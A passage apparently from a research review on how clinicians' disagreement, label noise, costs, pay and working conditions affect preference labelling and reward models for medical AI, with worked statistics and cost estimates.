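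But this is a correlation, and it explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Raters also disagreed more when judging whether a model had sought enough context (30.0%) than when judging its hedging (19.2%), so some of the effect may come from what they were judging rather than from the missing facts.

Physicians disagreed most often about answers of middling quality and agreed on the clearly good and clearly bad ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of physicians who passed an answer, so any answer that half of them passed was one they disagreed about. When Borgohain and Mariathas estimated quality without the case in question, the pattern persisted but was much weaker.

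### Three psychiatrists

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, found poor agreement among three psychiatrists. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists used eight five-point scales to score 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), ranged from 0.09 for whether a reply was clear about the limits of AI to 0.30 for active listening. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor.

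Jafari and colleagues stress that psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes are most dangerous. A psychiatrist's score differed from the group's average by 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The 0.14-point gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, and the psychiatrists disagreed just as much about replies that might reinforce hallucinations as about those concerning suicide.

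The ratings on the limits of AI are the strongest evidence that the splits were not careless mistakes. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 on this scale, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague scored 4. In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist explained that they gave a high mark only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The three psychiatrists also had different general priorities. The lenient one asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, the strict one emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, and the third cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. The third therefore considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made someone close the chat, while the lenient one found it acceptable.

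These interviews make a good case that experts can disagree for defensible reasons, but they don't establish how common this is. Each philosophy in the study belongs to one person, so the effect of the approach can't be separated from that of the individual. The three psychiatrists all trained in the United States, and they explained their scores only after they had finished scoring. The prompts were synthetic single messages, whereas a psychiatrist normally knows the patient's history and can ask questions. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof that needs replication, which is about right. They also recommend that developers stop aggregating towards a consensus, but three raters are weak evidence for such a broad recommendation.

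The statistics also exaggerate the problem for preference training. The psychiatrists scored replies instead of choosing between them, and the ICC counts differences in strictness as disagreement, though these need not change which reply a rater prefers. The ICC also falls when the replies are similar in quality, because there is little real difference to detect. Jafari and colleagues are also inconsistent about their harm scales. In their methods section, 5 is the best score on every scale, but in their results they treat a high harm score as more harm. If the methods section is right, the psychiatrist they present as the most worried about harm was the least worried.

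### Agreement depends on the question

Other clinicians have agreed well on replies to suicidal users. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each one. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and the three were unanimous on 74.7% of ratings. The clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and received feedback on their consistency while rating. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports a similar figure, an average kappa of 0.73, for raters who checked replies for features such as naming the danger or inviting the user to keep talking.

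The form in Bentley and colleagues' study helped clinicians agree partly by settling in advance what the psychiatrists had argued about. For example, it classes a chatbot that never discloses it is an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. Clinicians who apply this rule will give the same rating even if some of them think the rule is wrong. All six clinicians also worked for the same company, which may have given them a shared approach. Even so, when two of them disagreed, the most common split (27.5%) was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

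Agreement is also fairly high when there is a correct answer to check against. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked five models' answers to 200 exam-style questions. They could see a reference answer but did not discuss or practise the task together. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of answers on average, with a mean kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less on how hard the questions were, with an alpha of 0.21. In *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians who looked for planted mistakes in chains of medical reasoning reached a kappa of 0.69.

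At the other extreme, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 physicians 50 ethical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options. The physicians' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.24, and in 24 of the dilemmas neither option got more than 70% of the votes. This disagreement is to be expected, since the researchers designed the cases to set values against each other.

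Agreement on which of two answers is better, the judgement most preference training relies on, falls in between. ClinAlign's physicians made this kind of comparison, as did six doctors in *MedSonor* (2026), who judged answers from models that process clinical audio. Pairs of the *MedSonor* doctors agreed 59.6% of the time when they could choose either answer or a tie. They shared only 18 comparisons, so the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

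| What clinicians judged | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of replies to suicidal users, with a 30-item form | Bentley and colleagues | Alpha 0.77 |
| Which steps of an argument are wrong | Zheng and colleagues | Kappa 0.69 |
| Whether an answer is correct, given a reference answer | Philipp and colleagues | Kappa 0.61 |
| Which of two answers is better | Lyu and colleagues | Kappa 0.47 |
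| Which side to take in an ethical dilemma | Chandak and colleagues | Kappa 0.24 |
| How hard a question is | Philipp and colleagues | Alpha 0.21 |
| Quality and safety of mental health replies, from 1 to 5 | Jafari and colleagues | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |

The rows use different measures, so small gaps between them mean little. Broadly, clinicians agree more about specific facts than about overall quality or values.

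Agreement also depends on which model wrote the answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians who graded the same answers against the same criteria. Agreement was low in about 6% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in more than 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. A developer who collects labels in rounds should therefore measure agreement again as the model changes.

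### What random mistakes do to a reward model

Suppose that 90% of doctors, after careful thought, would prefer answer A to answer B, but 18% of the labels come out the wrong way round at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

$$0.9 \times 0.82 + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.756$$

The reward model learns a preference for A of about 76% instead of 90%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A still scores higher than B, but the gap between their scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.13. With β set to 1, ideal training on the noisy labels would multiply the odds of the language model writing A rather than B by about three, compared with nine for the true preference.

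Experiments on general preference data also show that noisy labels can harm training. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of pairs. The reward models' accuracy held up at first, but their confidence in the better answer fell towards 50%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can hide a loss of confidence that matters later in training. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) examined the finished language models and found that their performance can be highly sensitive to noise.

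The clearest medical experiment on flawed labels used a task with right answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset of medical risk scores labelled partly by GPT-4, and judged at least 27% of the test labels to be wrong or impossible to compute. They then ran the same reinforcement learning on the original labels and on labels they had recomputed. The model trained on the recomputed labels did better by 13.5 percentage points on cases that physicians had worked out by hand. This shows how much bad labels can harm training, though the errors here came from a language model rather than from differences of clinical opinion.

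### How far a majority vote helps

The 18% error rate comes from ClinAlign's unanimity figure. Assume that every pair has a better answer, that each physician picks it with the same probability q, and that their mistakes are independent. Three physicians are then unanimous when all are right or all are wrong:

$$q^3 + (1-q)^3 = 0.552$$

This gives q ≈ 0.82. The majority is right if at least two of the three are, which has probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 91%. Training on majority labels would return the learned preference in the example above to 83%.

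The assumption that all pairs are equally hard is probably wrong, and it greatly affects how much a majority vote appears to help. If 40% of the pairs were so clear that every physician got them right, and the other 60% were so close that physicians chose at random, three physicians would again be unanimous about 55% of the time. But a majority of random choices is still random, so the majority would be right on only 70% of pairs, no more often than a single physician. The truth probably lies between the two cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that noise in general-purpose preference data is also concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts.

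When most clinicians share a bias, adding votes makes the wrong label more likely. If 60% of them prefer the worse answer because it sounds reassuring, a panel of three will choose it 65% of the time and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. Medical preferences may carry this risk. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports a mismatch between 26,804 blind choices by clinicians and clinicians' separate ratings of harmlessness and accuracy. It examines a preference for longer answers and a dislike of cautious ones as possible reasons.

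If the 60% and the 40% both hold defensible views, the majority label hides the smaller group's view. With a small panel, which approach wins each pair depends on chance, so the model may learn a mixture of the two that no clinician would recognise.

### More context and more raters

To reduce disagreement, Borgohain and Mariathas favour adding the missing facts to a case. Even if this brought disagreement on the unclear conversations down to the level of the others, the overall rate in the conversations they sorted would fall from about 19% to 13%. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), adding context to vague general questions raised agreement between people by about 3 to 5 percentage points, which suggests the actual gain would be smaller.

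If developers add the missing context to every case before labelling it, clinicians never get the chance to prefer an answer that asks for more information. It would be better to leave the case as it is and tell them in advance how a good answer should handle a missing fact.

More raters help if their errors are independent. Under the simple assumptions above, a majority of five physicians would be right about 95% of the time. For averaged scores, the reliability of k raters follows from the ICC of one:

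$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1) \cdot \text{ICC}}$$

Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises their pooled ICC from 0.27 to 0.53. Reaching 0.75, the usual mark of excellent reliability, would take about eight psychiatrists overall and about 32 for the scale on the limits of AI. Even then, the average would only be a stable compromise between psychiatrists who want different things.

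An extra rater can also break a tie, but a two-to-one vote does not show that the majority is right. Philipp and colleagues normally had two physicians mark each answer and added another when there was no majority. This resolved 92% of the undecided answers.

If mistakes are random, having several doctors label the same pair is wasteful. A perfectly reliable label provides one bit of information. Three physicians who are each right 82% of the time provide about 0.94 bits if they label three different pairs, and 0.57 bits if they vote on one. The better reason to have several doctors read the same pair is to find where they disagree. A developer could do this for a sample of pairs and use single labels for the rest.

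### Dropping borderline pairs

Removing doubtful pairs is the simple remedy with the best experimental support. *Impact of Preference Noise* found filtering the most effective way to limit the damage from noisy preferences. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports better RLHF results from a reward model trained only on robust pairs. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences harmed the reward model, and reversing their labels improved it.

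All three studies used general conversations, where a pair is often borderline because people have little preference between the answers. In medicine, a pair may be borderline because two doctors strongly disagree. Keeping only ClinAlign's unanimous pairs would discard about 3,150 of 7,034, and might remove the most data on the subjects where guidance matters most. The reward model would still score answers on those subjects, but with less training data. Reversing labels is riskier still, because it overrides the clinician's judgment on the basis of a statistical pattern. A safer filter would drop pairs that clinicians call equally good and send pairs they strongly disagree on for review.

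### Modelling the spread of opinion

Instead of discarding a split vote, a developer can train on it. If a share p of the raters chose answer A, the loss becomes

$$L(\phi) = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-d)$$

where d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. With a two-to-one vote, the loss is smallest when d is 0.69, so the model learns a modest preference. With a unanimous vote, the loss keeps pushing the scores apart.

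Developers can do something similar with a single rater who grades how strong each preference is. They usually pick a number for each grade by hand, such as 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better" (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Binary Preferences*). The method in that paper instead learns from the data how large a score gap each grade stands for, and it predicts the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. Clinical judgment can still be hard to learn from graded preferences. A medical reward model in *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which used three grades, scored only 0.57 on precautions and 0.62 on treatment plans.

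These methods still give each answer one score, so a pair that everyone finds equal looks the same as a pair that splits doctors into two convinced camps. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested whether ordinary reward models could tell divided opinion from agreement, and they did slightly worse than chance. Models that predict both an average reward μ and a variance σ² for each answer could do it. In a common version, the probability that a rater prefers A is

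$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ turns the fraction into a probability by means of the normal distribution. The difficulty is that doubling every μ and every σ leaves the probability unchanged, so choices alone can't fix the size of the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) deals with this by adding coarse labels such as good, normal and bad. In medicine, clinicians could mark answers as safe or unsafe. This would also give the scores the safety threshold they otherwise lack.

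Knowing how much clinicians disagree is useful only if the system acts on it. Jafari and colleagues suggest that high disagreement should trigger more cautious behaviour or human review. Current models show no sign of making this adjustment on their own. Chandak and colleagues asked 12 models about each dilemma ten times. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times for 82% of the dilemmas, and its consistency was almost unrelated to how divided the physicians were.

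### Separate reward models for different clinical approaches

When clinicians' philosophies conflict, the most direct response is to stop merging their labels. Jafari and colleagues propose that clinicians declare their approach before labelling, so that a developer can choose whose judgments to use. A crisis line might train its model on labels from psychiatrists who put immediate safety first, while a service that helps people stay in treatment might favour labels from those who value engagement. This at least makes explicit a choice of values that developers otherwise make by accident when they average the labels.

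Separate reward models have not been properly tested with clinicians, and the evidence that they would help is mixed. In HealthBench, differences in doctors' overall strictness explained very little of the variance in the labels. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how individual doctors applied particular criteria explained roughly 8%, which is consistent with real differences of approach. But allowing for these differences did not change the large unexplained share, so separate reward models would leave most of the disagreement in place.

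Splitting the clinicians into three groups also leaves each reward model with about a third of the labels, unless the developer pays for more. The developer of a general chatbot can't know in advance whether a user will be in crisis or just curious, so the chatbot would have to select an approach from a few lines of text. For now, separate models make the most sense for services with a narrow purpose and a clinical team willing to defend one approach. Before building them, a developer should check that clinicians who declare the same approach agree with each other more than with the other clinicians.

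## What clinicians' labels cost and how many clinicians are available

Adding raters, reviewing disputed pairs and building separate reward models all take more of clinicians' time. A simple formula gives the cost of a set of labels:

$$C = (1 + f)\,\big(N k t w + N d\, t_a w_a\big) + R$$

N is the number of examples, k the number of judgments on each, t the hours per judgment and w the hourly pay. A share d of the examples goes to an adjudicator, who spends t_a hours on each and earns w_a an hour. A labelling platform may also charge a fee, which is a fraction f of the pay. R is the cost of recruiting and training the clinicians.

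Suppose three doctors, each paid $100 an hour, spend three minutes on each of 1,000 pairs. That takes 150 hours and costs $15,000. If 30% of the pairs then go to a specialist, who spends ten minutes on each at $200 an hour, the cost rises to $25,000. A 30% platform fee brings it to $32,500, and recruitment and training add $5,000, for a total of $37,500. The doctors' original judgments account for only 40% of that total.

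Published figures rarely include costs beyond the annotation itself. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, is unusual in describing its hiring. Over four weeks, 117 people applied through Upwork, 19 did a test task, seven had interviews and five got the work. The annotation cost $1,432.20, so the researchers' time on recruitment may well have been worth more than the labels.

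### ClinAlign's bill

Lyu and colleagues report that ClinAlign's physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80. That is about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 for each of the 7,034 examples.

Each example needed three choices between answers and an average of 2.7 reviews of its criteria. The paper doesn't make clear whether the reported hours include the choices. If they do, the 5.4 minutes per example allowed just under a minute for each choice or review. If they cover only the reviews, each review took about two minutes.

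Neither figure allows much time for careful review. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so one physician would need two and a half minutes just to read two 300-word answers, and three physicians would need 7.5 minutes in total. Some answers were probably shorter and some choices obvious, but physicians working at this pace could easily miss a subtle error even if they caught the glaring ones. The pace also makes it more likely that three quarters of the drafted criteria passed in the first loop because the reviewers were lenient.

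Clinicians in other projects had far more time. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had 20 clinicians write scoring criteria for AI-written clinic notes. For each case, the clinician read part of a consultation, compared three to five notes, picked the best and worst, and wrote a rubric. The researchers accepted a rubric only if a language model applied it three times and scored the best note above the worst each time. The clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics. At $100 an hour, each rubric took 17.7 minutes and cost about $29.50, compared with two cents for one written by a language model. The final dataset uses only 1,646 of the clinicians' rubrics, so each one in use took about 33 minutes and cost about $56.

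*ProMedical* (2026) reports about 30 minutes and $4 for each preference example, which implies that licensed physicians earned around $8 an hour. The oncologists in *CancerGUIDE* (2025) needed 46.5 minutes per patient because they had to read records averaging about 55,000 characters and follow a treatment guideline step by step. At $500 an hour, this cost about $388 per record and around $47,000 for all 121 records, which is three times ClinAlign's total cost for less than 2% as many examples.

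We can't infer from these times how long a ClinAlign example should have taken, because the tasks differ too much. But the times show that a price per label means little unless we also know how long each label took, since a developer can always make labels cheaper by giving clinicians less time to read.

### The same work at higher pay

Pay rates at Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to train AI systems, are a better guide to American prices. Its *Medical Expert* listing, a standing advertisement for health professionals of all kinds, offers $60 to $180 an hour. At those rates, ClinAlign's 632.2 hours would have cost between $37,932 and $113,796.

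The table below also estimates the cost of 700,000 examples, about the number of answers that OpenAI's physician network had reviewed by June 2026. One estimate uses ClinAlign's pace, and the other uses the 17.7 minutes that Shah and colleagues' clinicians spent on each accepted rubric.

| Examples | Minutes each | Hours | At $24 an hour | At $60 an hour | At $180 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
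| 7,034 | 5.4 | 632 | $15,173 | $37,932 | $113,796 |
| 7,034 | 17.7 | 2,075 | $50,000 | $125,000 | $374,000 |
| 700,000 | 5.4 | 63,000 | $1.5 million | $3.8 million | $11.3 million |
| 700,000 | 17.7 | 206,500 | $5.0 million | $12.4 million | $37.2 million |

The figures for 700,000 examples are illustrations, not estimates of what OpenAI paid. One physician checking one answer does less work than ClinAlign's physicians did for each example, but may work more slowly, and OpenAI's pay rates may be outside Mercor's range. The table also leaves out platform fees, recruitment and adjudication.

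A leading laboratory can afford any of these sums. Fortune (2026) cites Mercor's claim that it pays its experts about $2 million a day, at an average of $86 an hour. At that rate, even $37.2 million is less than Mercor pays experts across all professions in three weeks. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies where Mercor places its experts.

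University groups usually work on a much smaller scale. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapted health conversations for Japan, paid physicians about 860,000 yen (under $6,000) for 80 cases. That budget could pay for a few thousand quick preference labels or a few hundred careful ones. Covering ClinAlign's costs at American rates would probably require a separate grant.

When a hospital's own doctors label data, the main loss is their time with patients. If they did ClinAlign's 632 hours of labelling during the working day, they would give up about 1,900 appointments of 20 minutes. This is probably why hospital projects stay small. LLaMA-Clinic's internists, for example, stopped after two rounds because they lacked time.

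### What clinicians earn from training AI

Pay varies widely by country. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of triage advice, recruited physicians through the labelling company Centaur Labs and paid them $200 an hour in the United States and $125 elsewhere. The Japanese physicians earned about 10,750 yen an hour, or roughly $70. In Bangladesh, physicians who wrote and checked answers for *BanTMedQA* (2026) earned 360 to 450 taka, or about $3 to $4.

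Employers' own advertisements for English-speaking doctors mostly offer well above $100 an hour. A listing on Mediabistro offers doctors in the US, UK, Canada or Australia $130 to $170 an hour for at least 20 hours a week over six weeks, with a bonus of $30 an hour for the best performers. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects advertisements from many platforms, reports that median advertised pay for medicine and nursing ranged from $37 an hour at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. Some of this gap may reflect the mix of doctors and nurses, or of countries, rather than different pay for the same work.

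Figures by specialty come mainly from doctors' own reports. Mozibox's *What Doctors Are Earning to Train Medical AI* summarises 34 of them, with a median of $170 an hour and a range from $50 to $420, the highest being for radiology. Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation* lists individual reports of $150 for paediatrics and for psychiatry, $145 for family medicine, and $110 and $120 for anaesthesiology. Each of these numbers comes from only one or two doctors, so they can't establish that one specialty earns more than another. Mozibox also runs a jobs site for physicians, and doctors who are pleased with their pay may be more willing to report it.

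American rates are close to what doctors earn in the clinic. An advertisement for physicians from the recruiter Handshake AI carries a rough, automated Salary.com estimate of $277,730 a year for San Francisco, an expensive city. That is about $134 an hour for a 40-hour week, and less for the many doctors who work longer. A physician quoted by Mozibox says that most doctors who do this work could earn more from extra shifts, which is plausible if extra shifts pay better than ordinary hours. American doctors may do the work for its flexibility or out of curiosity, and attracting many more of them might require higher pay.

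Developers can spend less by hiring clinicians in countries where clinical wages are low. The Bangladeshi physicians were paid 4 to 30% more than the equivalent for a doctor starting in government service. But doctors in these countries work with different drugs, guidelines and emergency services. If the model will advise American patients, their judgments could introduce errors that look like ordinary disagreement.

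### A shortage of money or a shortage of people

Training AI uses very little of the medical workforce. If a full-time doctor works 1,800 hours a year, 63,000 hours is a year's work for 35 doctors, and 206,500 hours is a year's work for 115. The United States has roughly a million practising physicians, so 115 is about 0.01% of them. The Association of American Medical Colleges projected in 2024 that the country would have a shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 physicians by 2036. Taking 115 doctors out of practice for a year would add less than 1% to the low end of that range.

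The work also does not need many clinicians. If OpenAI's 260 physicians had shared the 63,000 hours equally, each would have worked about 240 hours, or six full-time weeks. Some doctors in Mozibox's data already spend 10 to 20 hours a week on AI training alongside full-time clinical jobs.

In a small specialty, the number of available doctors can limit labeling before the budget does. Suppose a country has 300 doctors who treat a group of rare cancers, and a tenth of them are willing to label. A developer wants three opinions on each of 7,000 cases, and each opinion takes 46.5 minutes, as in *CancerGUIDE*. The work would take 16,275 hours, or more than ten hours a week for a year from each of the 30 volunteers. Doubling the pay might persuade more of the 300 to label, but it can't increase the number of specialists.

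Less common languages add to the problem, because a developer needs doctors with both the right specialty and the right language. OpenAI's network covers 26 specialties and 49 languages, or 1,274 combinations. If each of its 260 physicians had one specialty and two languages, they could cover at most 520 combinations. Even if a neurologist who speaks Welsh or Amharic exists, a developer has to find her and persuade her to take part. Traditional recruiters take months to find specialists of this kind, according to Kim's *Mercor*, a profile by an investment firm's research arm.

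Researchers often respond by using fewer doctors per case. *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* describes clinicians from several countries who marked the answers to set questions in hospital records. Because the work was slow and physicians were scarce, one clinician handled each report and a second looked at only ten of them, so disagreements could be detected only in those ten. The two clinicians' answers matched on 92.1% of the 443 questions that both had answered. On another 139 questions, they disagreed about whether the question was relevant. Counting those as disagreements lowers the figure to about 70%.

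### Three Chinese doctors who left

Hourly rates are also a poor measure of working conditions, which affect both label quality and how long clinicians stay. Yicai's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (roughly, "The doctors who train large models can't go on", 2026) presents interviews with three people, identified by pseudonyms, who had quit such jobs.

Zhong Sheng, a medical graduate without a doctor's licence, spent three years at a company in Hangzhou that sells software to hospitals. Zhong extracted diagnoses, drugs and outcomes from patients' records and labelled them for a model. A new patient's record took two or three minutes, and a long history could take more than 20. The daily target was 150 patients at first, but it rose until even 300 no longer earned full performance pay, and Zhong's income fell by more than half. At two and a half minutes each, 300 of the simplest records would take twelve and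 a half hours, so nobody could meet the target and still read the complicated records properly.

Zhou Yan, who had trained in neurosurgery, graded real conversations between users and an internet company's health assistant. The job paid 13,000 yuan a month, compared with about 5,000 in a community clinic. Two people scored each conversation, argued until they agreed and passed the result to a team leader. An unwritten rule limited how often they could give full marks. The leader sent the work back if they did so too often, so they looked for faults in answers they thought were good.

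A rule against giving too many full marks could seriously damage training data. Taking a point off every excellent answer would leave the ranking unchanged, but when graders search for faults only to comply with the rule, chance decides which good answers lose points. A reward model trained on those scores would learn noise about the answers a developer most wants it to recognise. The scores would also make it look as if the assistant always had room to improve.

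Lin Jing, a dermatologist with more than 20 years' experience, worked part-time for a company, naming skin conditions from single photographs. The doctors had no shared standard for how detailed a diagnosis should be, and the time they spent reconciling their answers was unpaid, so two or three hours of work earned one hour's wage. When the company invited Lin back, it had introduced training in which a manager told doctors not to diagnose very rare conditions. Lin suspected that rare diagnoses caused disagreements, which took time to settle, and turned the job down. If that was the reason, the company was raising agreement between its doctors, as measured by kappa, by discarding some of what a senior dermatologist knows, and a model trained on the labels would learn to miss rare diseases.

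Three interviews are enough to show that such pressures exist and how they might affect labels, but not how common they are, especially since the article includes only people who had left. Zhong's quotas also applied to extracting facts from records rather than comparing answers, so they are weak evidence about preference labelling. The unpaid time is not unique to China, since Mozibox reports the same complaint from American doctors about Handshake.

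A developer that buys labels through a contractor should ask about quotas, the rules for full marks and unpaid hours. Someone who earns $60 for each paid hour but works two or three hours to get it earns $20 to $30 an hour.

### Choosing which cases clinicians see

Developers can save clinicians' time most directly by not showing them pairs whose labels they can already predict. If a reward model's accurate estimate is that a doctor has a 95% chance of preferring one answer, her choice provides 0.29 bits of information on average. If the estimate is 50% for each answer, her choice provides one bit, more than three times as much for the same amount of reading.

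Choosing examples in this way is called active learning. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many earlier methods borrowed their selection rules from classical experimental design, which doesn't fit preference data well. Their two methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic preference data, none of it specifically medical.

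In medicine, choosing the pairs a reward model is least certain about can waste labels, because doctors themselves would be split on many of them. One more doctor's choice on such a pair is close to random, whereas a label helps if the model is uncertain because it has seen too few similar cases. One way to tell the two kinds of pair apart is to train several reward models on different parts of the data. If the models confidently make opposite predictions, more labels should resolve the disagreement, but if they all predict an even split, the doctors are probably split too.

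The largest measured saving comes from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*. Their method starts by having a language model label every pair. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculate

$$\Delta = r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)$$

where y_c is the answer the language model chose. A large positive Δ means that the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data, so it is probably right. A Δ near zero or below suggests a hard case or a mistake. People label pairs from this doubtful region, while the method simply reverses the labels with the most negative values. The corrected pairs and the most trustworthy machine labels then train a new reward model, and the process repeats. On general conversations and summaries, it matched the accuracy of full human labelling with only 6 to 7% of the human annotations.

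If that saving carried over to medicine, 63,000 hours would shrink to about 4,000, but it probably would not carry over in full. The method finds labels that are inconsistent with the others, so it can't find a mistake that the language model makes every time. If a model always prefers the reply that tells an asthmatic patient to wait a day, the reward model will learn that preference, and those pairs will have a large positive Δ. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the confident labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. A medical developer should check many more, particularly among emergencies.

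Ye and colleagues used a similar idea to correct the dataset of medical risk scores. Five copies of a language model recalculated each score without seeing the original label, and the researchers kept an answer if at least four copies agreed. They then ranked the 1,047 test cases by how far the new answer was from the old one and gave three physicians 50 of the most contentious, about 5% of the total. The new labels matched the physicians' answers in 74% of those cases and the original labels in 20%. These percentages apply only to the contentious cases. Because no physician worked through the other 997, the study also doesn't measure how much less accurate the new labels are than labels from a full physician review.

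### Cheaper annotators first, specialists for disputes

A developer can also divide the work by difficulty. For example, two residents (doctors in specialist training) might each spend three minutes on a pair at $60 an hour, and a specialist at $200 an hour might spend three minutes on each dispute. If the residents disagree 30% of the time, like ClinAlign's physicians, the average pair costs $9, compared with $23 if specialists fill all three roles. The specialists' time falls even more steeply, from 6.9 minutes per pair to 0.9, which matters most in fields where specialists are scarce.

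The saving depends on how often disputes arise and how long they take to resolve. ClinAlign's physicians disagreed on about 3,150 pairs. Having a specialist spend ten minutes on each, at $200 an hour, would have cost about $105,000, seven times what the project actually spent.

Residents can match specialists on a well-defined task. In *Automating Clavien–Dindo classification with large language models in percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, 15 urology residents and six senior urologists graded complications of kidney stone surgery on a standard scale. The residents scored 0.94 and the senior urologists 0.95 for agreement with the reference answers, where 1 is perfect, and years in practice made no detectable difference. Because the scale has explicit definitions, the result is little evidence of whether a resident would notice that a fluent treatment plan is wrong for a particular patient.

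Using less specialised doctors is safer when they work from something a specialist has already written. The tasks in *PhysicianBench* (2026) come from real electronic consultations, in which a subspecialist had answered another doctor's question. Eleven clinicians, most of them in internal medicine, checked that each task and its scoring points still matched the subspecialist's answer. Because that answer already contained the expert judgment, the researchers didn't have to hire a subspecialist for every case.

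Dividing the work between cheaper annotators and experts can fail badly when the annotators have to find errors unaided. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had a mixed group of medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. These first-pass annotators were paid from $18 an hour, compared with $130 for the general practitioners who later settled doubtful cases. GPT-5 also searched the answers for errors. The researchers sent 834 passages to medical experts, mostly because the annotators disagreed with each other or GPT-5 had flagged something they had not. The first-pass annotators had caught only about one in six of the errors that the experts confirmed.

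That rate is worse than the annotators' performance on the whole dataset, because the researchers chose passages where somebody had probably missed something. The experts also saw comments pointing to possible errors, which may have made them more likely to find one. But the study still shows a weakness in sending only disputes to specialists. The first-pass annotators had raised no dispute in 389 of the passages, and experts reviewed those only because GPT-5 objected. GPT-5 was not a sufficient safeguard either, as it missed about a quarter of the errors that the experts confirmed.

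Philipp and colleagues suggest having a language model grade the straightforward answers and defer to a physician on the rest. They have not yet tested this, and the models in their study rarely abstained, so a developer couldn't rely on a model to identify which cases to hand over.

A random audit would catch some of the errors that annotators agree on. In the example with two residents, having a specialist recheck 5% of the pairs they agreed on would add about 35 cents to the average cost of $9 per pair. If the specialist often overruled them, the developer would know that the task was too hard for the cheaper annotators and could stop before paying for thousands more labels.

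## Fine-tuning on answers and edits written by clinicians

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a clinician writes one good answer and the model learns to reproduce it, so nobody has to compare answers. Part of the training data already exists, because clinicians write replies and notes as part of their job, and some now do so by correcting a model's draft.

### What a model can learn from an expert's answer

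Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works well for anything the example shows directly, such as the format of a clinic note or the facts a specialist would mention. But it doesn't teach the model which departures from the example would be dangerous. A large set of examples can partly make up for this, but only for the dangers it covers. For instance, the model may learn from many examples that breathless patients should go to hospital.

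Expert answers can also teach a model to make things up. A doctor who writes a discharge summary may know things that aren't in the notes, perhaps because she spoke to the patient's family. A model that has only the notes can't know these details, yet SFT trains it to produce them. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, fine-tuned three small models on summaries that clinicians had written for real hospital stays. The models' summaries became more like what clinicians write, but all three models became less faithful to the patient's record on all three measures the researchers used.

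### The time it takes to write an answer

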